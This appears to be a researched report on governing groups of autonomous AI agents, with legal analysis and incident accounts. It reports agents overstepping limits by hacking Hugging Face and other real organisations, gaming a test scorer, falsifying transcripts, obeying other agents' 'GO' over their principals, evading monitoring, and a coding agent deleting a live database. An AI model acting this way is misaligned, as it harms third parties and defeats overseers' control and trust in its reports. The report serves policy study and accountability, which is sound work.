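# Are groups of AI agents acting without human direction a separate governance problem from AI tools used by one person?

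## What is the difference between an AI tool, an AI agent and a group of agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps. It plans, acts through software and adjusts to the results until it judges the task done. Companies now use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and some agents pass work to other agents. A few have done things that nobody asked for. Lawyers and officials disagree about whether this calls for new rules. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, took the position in September 2026 that an AI agent is a tool and that whoever builds or deploys it is responsible for it under existing law. The other position is that groups of agents need separate governance because their autonomy, large numbers and chains of delegation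 invalidate the assumptions behind legal responsibility and oversight.

An AI tool responds to one person's request and leaves the next step to that person. A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents, each able to affect what the others do or know. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access and permissions.

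### The loop and the link

Most current agents run on a large language model, software that generates text from the text it receives. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how developers turn such a model into an agent. The model produces a plan. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into an action, such as a click on a booking site, and feeds the outcome back to the model. The model revises its plan and the cycle repeats. Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. They say a system "plans" only in the sense that its output would count as planning if a person had produced it. The same caution applies to words like "decides" and "judges".

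Because of the loop, nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance. An agent can also base its next several actions on its own mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it.

Agents are linked when one can affect another, for example through a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. A multi-agent system requires such links, so two agents that change entries in the same calendar form one, but ten copies of an agent working on ten unrelated errands do not. Each linked agent's output depends partly on the others', and Reid and colleagues argue that the behavior of the whole system cannot be fully predicted from any single agent's design.

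### One business trip, three set-ups

Reid and colleagues give an example that shows the differences. A contractor on a short job has to fly to Sydney for a conference and stay two nights near the venue.

With a chatbot, the contractor types the request and gets back a list of flights and hotels. The list may contain a flight that does not exist, or miss a cheaper one, but nothing is booked until the contractor goes to the airline's website and pays.

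A single AI agent given the errand can make a purchase, not just produce a list. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes a similar case. The agent breaks the goal into parts (find accommodation, choose transport, stay within the budget), then books through a web browser, downloads the boarding passes and prepares an itinerary. Such products exist. Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, reports that Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants.

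A booking agent can still leave the important decision to the traveller. In a live trial that four companies announced in November 2026, an agent searched for a flight and, after the traveller had approved the exact booking and price, booked it, paid and had the ticket issued. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports that Mastercard's system ties the approval to the transaction and stops the payment if the two do not match. Any further purchase needs a new approval, and the agent never sees the card number. The companies have given no date for a commercial service.

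In the last set-up, an orchestrating agent divides the errand, passing the flight to a travel agency's agent and the room to the hotel's agent. The Law Commission imagines the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent agreeing on a room and a price with little or no human oversight. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe the resulting chain of delegation, which runs from the principal (the person on whose behalf the work is done) through the orchestrating agent to the agents that do the parts.

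The principal may see very little of that chain. A2A, a protocol for delegation between agents, is designed on the assumption that the receiving agent is opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the delegating side receives a task number, notice of each stage the task reaches and a card that identifies the other agent. It does not receive the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan.

In Reid and colleagues' invented version of the Sydney trip, the booking goes wrong even though there are only two agents and both serve the same company. The company's assistant passes the request to a booking agent in a plain sentence that is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with what is usually true of the company's travellers, who tend to be executives leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong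 airport. Reid and colleagues propose using a form with named fields, so that the booking agent stops and asks when a field is empty. A company can impose such a form on its own agents, but it would have to persuade the hotel to accept one.

### Autonomy and number

These set-ups differ in how many agents interact and in autonomy, which is how far an AI agent can choose and carry out actions without a person's approval.

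*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, lists scales that measure autonomy by how well the agent performs tasks, by the agent's role towards the user, or by the user's role towards the agent. The user's role is the most helpful for questions of responsibility because it shows what a person could have prevented. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five such roles. An operator does the planning, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises the last two roles: an approver hears from the agent only when a specified risk needs approval, and an observer can only monitor.

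Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They take one agent and one research request, hold the agent's model, software and environment fixed, and describe how it would work at different levels of autonomy. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a crude agent that runs calculations in the background all day with nobody watching has high autonomy.

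So autonomy and number can vary separately, which gives four cases:

| | One AI system | Several linked agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | A chatbot suggests flights and the traveller books | One agent finds a flight, another prepares the payment, and the traveller approves each step |
| **High autonomy** | One agent chooses and buys the flight within a budget | An orchestrating agent passes the trip to other companies' agents, which agree terms with no person approving them |

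This report compares an AI tool used by one person, in the top left of the grid, with a group of agents acting without human direction, in the bottom right. Both variables differ between these cases, so comparing them cannot show whether a problem comes from one variable or from both together. Suppose nobody can work out who should pay for a ruined trip in the bottom-right case. If the cause is that no person approved the booking, a lone autonomous agent would create the same difficulty. If the cause is that four companies were involved in the trip, the difficulty would remain even if the traveller had approved every step. The difficulty may also arise only when both conditions hold.

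There is some evidence that the combination of several agents and autonomy matters. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026, they found customer-service systems with several agents but little autonomy, in which one agent directs a query to a specialist agent. Often only one agent is active at a time, and it receives all of the original context, so there is little room for misunderstanding between agents. This suggests that having several agents does not necessarily cause problems, although the evidence comes from conversations with selected firms, not a count of failures. The consultations also found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other deliberately, with coding the main exception.

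Real systems do not always fit neatly into the grid. A deployer does not always choose which column its system falls in. Reid and colleagues warn that if a company builds an agent to deal with human customers and a customer sends an agent too, the company becomes part of a multi-agent system it did not plan. A system can also be placed in the wrong row. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. On their scale, an agent that asks its user's permission at every step would look closely supervised, even if that user is another agent and no person is involved. In the grid, autonomy depends on whether a person gives approval, so agents that only approve one another belong in the bottom row.

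### Three kinds of human direction

"Without human direction" is also ambiguous, because a person nearly always starts the agent. That person may direct a specific act, as the traveller in the November trial did by approving one booking at one price. Or they may direct only the goal, so that an agent told to "get me to Sydney on Tuesday for under $600" chooses the airline, the hour and the airport. Some conduct is not directed in either way. If the conference hotel is full and the agent breaks into the hotel's reservation system to cancel another guest's room, the contractor did not ask for the break-in, or for anything that a reasonable person would take to include it.

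Autonomy describes how a developer or deployer has set up a system, while direction describes a particular action. A single agent can therefore take all three kinds of action during one task. A highly autonomous agent may do exactly what its user had in mind, and an agent with frequent checkpoints may still do something unwanted between checkpoints.

The line between pursuing a directed goal and acting without direction is hard to draw. The business-class ticket from the wrong airport was a bad way of doing what the contractor wanted, but it is natural to say that the contractor's goal still covered it. The break-in served the same goal, yet few people would say that the contractor had directed it. In a Law Commission example, two competing companies each deploy an agent, and the agents collude on price without the companies' knowledge. Each company may have asked only for good sales. The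 issue has also arisen in practice, most prominently in OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI, in the summer of 2026. Zweifel-Keegan attributes the hack to improperly confined agents.

### The basic kinds of liability

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. The Law Commission points out that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one, and claims must be brought against a person or a company. How much the lack of human direction matters depends on the kind of liability.

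Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone foreseeable harm. A shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor all morning is liable to a customer who slips on it, if the customer can show that the carelessness caused the fall. Courts judge reasonable care partly by industry standards and best practice. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) note in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* that nobody has yet clearly adapted those standards to AI agents.

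Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness and usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities. For example, a demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall may have to pay even if it took every precaution.

Product liability makes producers liable for harm caused by defective products, even to people who had no dealings with the producer. If a new toaster catches fire because of a defect and burns its owner, the owner can claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this no-fault liability for physical harm, but the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Act's application to IT systems is unclear.

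Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If an employed courier carelessly knocks down a cyclist on a delivery, the employer is liable even if it did nothing wrong. A business is not normally liable in this way for an independent contractor. According to the legal statement that Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises, the same rule covers an employee's careless use of AI, but under English law nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI system itself.

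The mental element is the intention, knowledge or recklessness that most crimes, and some private claims, require. For example, a witness who gives the wrong date in court commits perjury only if they knew the statement was false or did not believe it was true. When AI is involved, the Law Commission explains, the person's state of mind counts, not the system's.

### What would make the problem distinct

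A governance problem can be separate in some respects but not others, so we need to ask whether the difference between the cases changes three things: who is liable, what harm occurs, and which controls work and who can use them.

Self-driving cars show that autonomy can change who is liable for speeding without changing how dangerous speeding is to pedestrians. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Soder and colleagues explain, the person in the driver's seat is not liable for speeding while the car is driving itself. The manufacturer or software developer typically is. Soder and colleagues propose a similar shift in liability for AI agents, from the user towards the developer as the user's control shrinks.

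When applying the test of harm, it is easy to mistake more of an old harm for a new one. An agent that buys the wrong ticket does more damage than a chatbot that recommends it, but the mistake is the same. Price collusion between agents is a new kind of harm, because it requires at least two of them. Reid and colleagues say that many, but not all, of the group failures they examine spread or enlarge failures that begin in a single agent. Showing that groups cause more damage would therefore not be enough to show that they cause a different kind.

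Mastercard's check on the traveller's approval works when a person has approved a specific booking and price, but it has much less to check against when the traveller has given only a goal. Control also becomes harder when more companies are involved. A deployer can change or stop its own agents, but it needs an agreement to bind a partner's agents and may have no control over a stranger's agents on the open internet. Sometimes the useful control belongs to someone outside the chain of delegation. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. The ban applies even if the traveller has approved the fare and is content to let the agent buy it.

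## What have groups of agents done without being told to?

The best-documented case of linked agents causing harm that nobody asked for is the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software, and for several days hundreds of the agents under test worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI's knowledge. Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers found in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

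### What OpenAI assigned

Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems. In each problem, the agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, called the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that the agent should use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used another method. OpenAI's report does not include their exact wording, as Forlini notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also intended each agent to work without access to the internet or the other agents.

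OpenAI told its agents to attack one specified test environment, not Hugging Face or computers in general. For this reason, Leech and Fraser (2026) argue in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* that the agents were not just following instructions.

Several of OpenAI's choices nevertheless made trouble more likely. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had also removed protections that its customers' agents run with, in order to measure the models' full capabilities. The software that blocks dangerous cyber work was off, and OpenAI's system for monitoring agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it, among other things, to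 persist with hard tasks and to collaborate with other agents.

### What the agents did

The isolation failed on 8 July, when an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it, and they began to reply. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on this unsanctioned message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. By the end of 13 July, the agents on the board had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

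The agents formed a hierarchy that nobody at OpenAI had designed. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with a much larger computing budget, which sent out hundreds of assignments. Recipients often split up their assignments and passed parts on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

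The agents were trying to pass their test. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how that scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Under either explanation, the attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check and the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting their flags. They were pursuing the assigned goal, but that goal did not justify the attack.

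Many agents wrote in their transcripts that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and most of them carried on. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is evidence against Fortune's (2026) suggestion, made in late July, a month before the two investigations appeared, that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. Some agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

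Some agents treated other agents as entitled to give permission. In an exchange that OpenAI published, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but stopped, noting that its task did not cover this. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent then went ahead on that agent's direction, describing the message as an "authorization". Wijk and colleagues also examined the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. That number is approximate because an AI system sorted the reasons and the investigators did not check the results closely.

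The harm to Hugging Face was serious but limited. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data to public pages. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The damage seems to have consisted of exposed information and the cost of cleaning up. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later attacked OpenAI itself, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

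### What staff knew, and when

The first signs appeared two months before the attack. This timeline, based on OpenAI's technical report, shows the agents' activity alongside what people knew at the time.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Began leaving notes for one another during training | No recorded reaction |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access |
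| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal OpenAI service during a cybersecurity test | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the same service until it went down | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and let cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
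| 16–17 July | Turned back to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, connect its agents to the intrusion and say so publicly |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

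The lapse after 27 June is the hardest to excuse. By then, two weeks before the attack, responders had identified the test, the message board and the fact that agents were moving through the network. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant.

OpenAI accepts much of this. It writes that the incident "should never have occurred", that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to it, and that some of those warnings should have led to an earlier response. It also acknowledges that its strongest safeguards did not cover all internal tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be generous, since it improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behavior after it knew what had happened. Nobody told the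 agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI found that some training tasks had unintentionally rewarded similar behavior. Models were rewarded for getting around restrictions, and this kind of cheating became more common as training went on.

### New danger or ordinary failure?

OpenAI presents the incident as a warning that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". In the technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

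Others see a company that mishandled a security problem. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed warning signs and gaps in monitoring and governance. Leech and Fraser say OpenAI detected problems three times and either dismissed them or failed to escalate them. They also criticise both August reports for not examining whether OpenAI was negligent. The outside investigation did not examine this because its agreed terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

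These readings are largely compatible, because OpenAI's phrase refers to where the plan to attack came from, while its critics are asking who could have stopped it. A shopkeeper can be liable for an accidental spill, and OpenAI can likewise be at fault for an attack that no one there wanted. This is consistent with the FTC chair's position that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it.

By 27 June, some OpenAI staff knew that agents with instructions to hack, and without the usual safeguards, had already got outside their boundaries. That was reason enough to stop the tests, even if staff could not foresee the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's best defence would be that nobody could have foreseen it, because the agents used previously unknown software flaws and coordination on this scale had no precedent. Whether failing to stop the tests was negligent is for a court to decide, and whether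 anyone committed a crime depends on what intent hacking law requires. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

However many agents took part, OpenAI was the only company to hold to account in this case. It built the models, deployed the agents, ran the systems they escaped from and kept the records.

### The same harm from single agents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth. By then Anthropic had automatically searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

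In each case Anthropic had given a model a fictional scenario and told it to break into a target machine and find a piece of secret information. The prompt said that there was no internet access. This was wrong, because Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The results varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
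- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 after it had been unable to abandon its task.

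Anthropic reports that every run involved a single instance of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents. A single autonomous agent can therefore break into the systems of an organisation that no person chose as a target. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything.

The Claude models stayed closer to their instructions than OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic had told them to attack something and had set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic at first blamed the test set-up more than the models, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It changed its view after researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from chosen points and altered the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did little to change the model's behavior, and the model stopped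 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

So the dispute about whether to blame the security or the agent can also arise with a single agent. Such an incident can also happen without a mistake about internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, using internet access the testers had given it on purpose.

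### What the numbers added

Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's agents, working as a group, reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability would probably have missed. Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. A lone agent has little reason to try such an experiment, since it may not be able to use the result afterward, but in the group other agents could learn from the result on the message board. Agents close to the end of their budgets volunteered to run these experiments, sometimes after considerable pressure from their peers.

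The group was also harder to stop. When an agent's run ended, its discoveries stayed on the board for other agents to use. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the first board, but the agents had another within days. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds of agents switched to that attack within hours.

Peer pressure seems to have weakened the agents' restraint, as with the agent that waited for a "GO", but it occasionally had the opposite effect. One agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to a dataset and asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of an outsider, and the first agent dropped it.

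It is uncertain how much of the damage came from having many agents. The agents duplicated work, got in each other's way and, as far as the investigators could tell, never found the general method they sought for fooling the scorer. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the coordination helped. Their transcripts come from agents that used the board, so they have no comparison group of similar agents that never found it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents cannot serve as comparison groups for each other, because their models, training and tasks all differed. It is reasonable to conclude that the links between agents made the intrusion broader and more persistent, but nobody has run the same test with and without those links.

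### Proving that nobody directed an act

The evidence that no human directed the Hugging Face attack is unusually good, but it has gaps. OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but it set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, but they could not rule out more skilful ones that they had missed. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

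None of this suggests that a person secretly ordered the attack, but finding out whether anyone did seems to take a lot of work, even when one cooperative company holds nearly all the records. Investigators also cannot assume that an agent's stated reasons are true. Anthropic now regrets having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

There is usually much less evidence about what agents do on the open internet. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted attention in early 2026. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), it claimed more than a million registered agent accounts, which interacted with one another and with outside services. If that figure is accurate, Moltbook was far larger than OpenAI's message board, which had 1,200 agents.

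We can't infer from Moltbook's membership figure how much undirected activity took place there, because one person can run many agents, and a person can write a post and pass it off as an agent's. Even when an agent did write a post, readers can't tell from the post alone whether its owner let it post whatever it liked, gave it a standing instruction to promote some opinion, or typed in the idea a minute earlier.

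The same difficulty arises when a single agent does harm. Yao discusses a case from February 2026 in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer. Its operator had reportedly given it minimal prompts and broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. If that is accurate, nobody directed the attack. However, an operator who had ordered it would have good reason to give the same account, and the volunteer had only the post as evidence.

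Yao proposes that courts should treat the log of a person's interaction with an agent as the main evidence, and look for the point where the agent departed from what the person had authorised. This would help if the log is complete and unaltered, and its holder has to hand it over. With a group of agents, one log may not be enough. Suppose the coding agent had attacked the volunteer because another agent suggested it. The coding agent's log would contain no human instruction, but the other agent's owner might have ordered the suggestion. Investigators at OpenAI could often trace a message back to the agent that wrote it and read that agent's reasoning. On an open network, the other agent's log belongs to a stranger, who may not have kept it. If the law excused people whenever nobody could prove they had directed their agents, it would reward those who kept no records.

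## Does existing law already make people answer for what their AI does?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, thinks an AI system's actions can usually be traced through records to a person. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Ferguson told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that AI companies had claimed their systems escaped human control, but audit trails, the logs of what an agent received and did, later showed that the systems were following instructions. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson sees human-sounding language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He also thinks Congress should wait until product liability and consumer protection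 law prove insufficient before passing new laws.

Ferguson has allies on both sides of US politics. According to Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), the White House wants to use lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that US law covers agents that act outside their instructions. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, also wants the government to enforce existing laws, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

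### Did the agents do what they were told?

The best argument for treating agents as tools is that an agent has only the power that people give it. Someone chooses the model, connects it to other software, hands over passwords and decides which actions need approval. Brinsa illustrates this with an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent there ran into a login problem. It found an access key for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the key to delete the storage that held the live database and its backups. This took about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but it never exceeded its access, because the key could delete live data and the cloud platform did not require confirmation.

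PocketOS is a good example of human responsibility, but not of an agent following instructions. Ferguson's claim about audit trails fits the Hugging Face attack poorly for the same reason, since many of the agents there wrote that the attack was outside their task. The claim fits Anthropic's incidents better because its instructions were looser.

Ferguson could reply that OpenAI's training had rewarded models for getting around restrictions. That is relevant to whether OpenAI was at fault, but the reward was unintended, so it doesn't show that OpenAI instructed the models to do this. In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, Higgins (2026) makes a more modest argument about other incidents at OpenAI, in which agents got into government databases. Higgins writes that the agents did things OpenAI had not predicted, but that nothing seems to have restricted them from doing so.

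The case for liability doesn't depend on Ferguson's claim either. If companies were liable for their agents because the agents obeyed, a company could defend itself with logs showing that its agents had disobeyed, and companies with the least controllable agents would face the least legal risk. It makes more sense to hold a company responsible because it put the agent to work and gave it access.

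Ferguson's past decisions suggest he would not apply even that principle to everyone who builds AI. As an FTC commissioner in 2024, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. In Brinsa's summary, Ferguson's view is that a company selling a product with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. On that reasoning, a developer might escape liability when a customer misuses its agent. OpenAI could not make that argument about Hugging Face, because it was running the agents itself.

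### The FTC inquiry

The FTC confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating AI companies. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. A senior official said Ferguson was already concerned about the companies before the Hugging Face attack made the matter more urgent. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR. Two of the three outside investigators of the attack work there.

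On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over evidence. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC planned to send demands to outside organisations later and to make executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* but declined to say more. Such demands can precede a lawsuit but do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

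It is unclear how well a case about escaped agents would fit the FTC's powers, which cover unfair and deceptive practices. A deception case requires a misleading statement, which may be why the FTC wants the marketing materials. An unfairness case requires substantial injury that people could not avoid, as Ferguson argued in the Rytr dissent. The FTC has sued companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data, and a similar case might work if agents exposed customers' information. But the known harm at Hugging Face was mostly to the company itself.

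A public inquiry matters more here because private lawsuits may never come. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). Victims also cannot sue over an intrusion they do not know about. The same article reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until outside researchers found out. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose these incidents, because AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only of "critical safety incidents", such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

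The administration seems to have noticed this gap. In early October the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs, announced a new demand that AI companies report and fix incidents immediately. Two weeks earlier, Ferguson had said it was too early for new laws.

### Laws and rulings that ignore autonomy

**California's AB 316**, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants in civil suits who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that this bar is narrow. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, and the statute does not create strict liability. A claimant therefore still has to win under some other law, such as negligence. AB 316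 also has no rule for dividing responsibility along a chain of companies. Neither Lee and colleagues nor the law firm FKKS cites a decision that applies it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for false information its chatbot gave a customer. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Carelessness was easy to find because another page of the same website stated the policy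 correctly. The decision does not bind US courts, and the chatbot only gave information.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear with its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", and so treated them as Google's own statements. It also rejected the defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check for themselves. The ruling may not stand, and it concerned summaries rather than agents. But that defence would be even weaker for an agent that books a flight without pausing for confirmation, because the user has nothing to check until the money is spent.

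Amazon v. Perplexity concerned Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request and bought things for them. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered a preliminary injunction against Perplexity because, FKKS explains, Comet had permission from the customers to enter their accounts but not from Amazon. Perplexity had to answer for what its agent did even though its customers had directed it. The injunction did not award damages, and the case is now before an appeals court.

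Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise forbids courts to reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped make it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The drafters of the 1999 act described an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so Ferguson's position is at least 27 years old. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

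It is still uncertain when an AI agent's action is attributable to its user. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to spend no more than $600 and it buys a $900 ticket. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the traveller bought the ticket and owes $900. A court could instead apply the law on human agents. FKKS explains that the court would then ask whether the traveller had authorised the purchase, or had given the airline good reason to think so. If neither was true, the traveller might owe nothing. Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that companies cannot blame faulty AI. But in contract cases this could be more lenient than treating the agent as a tool, because a company could argue that its agent had exceeded its authority.

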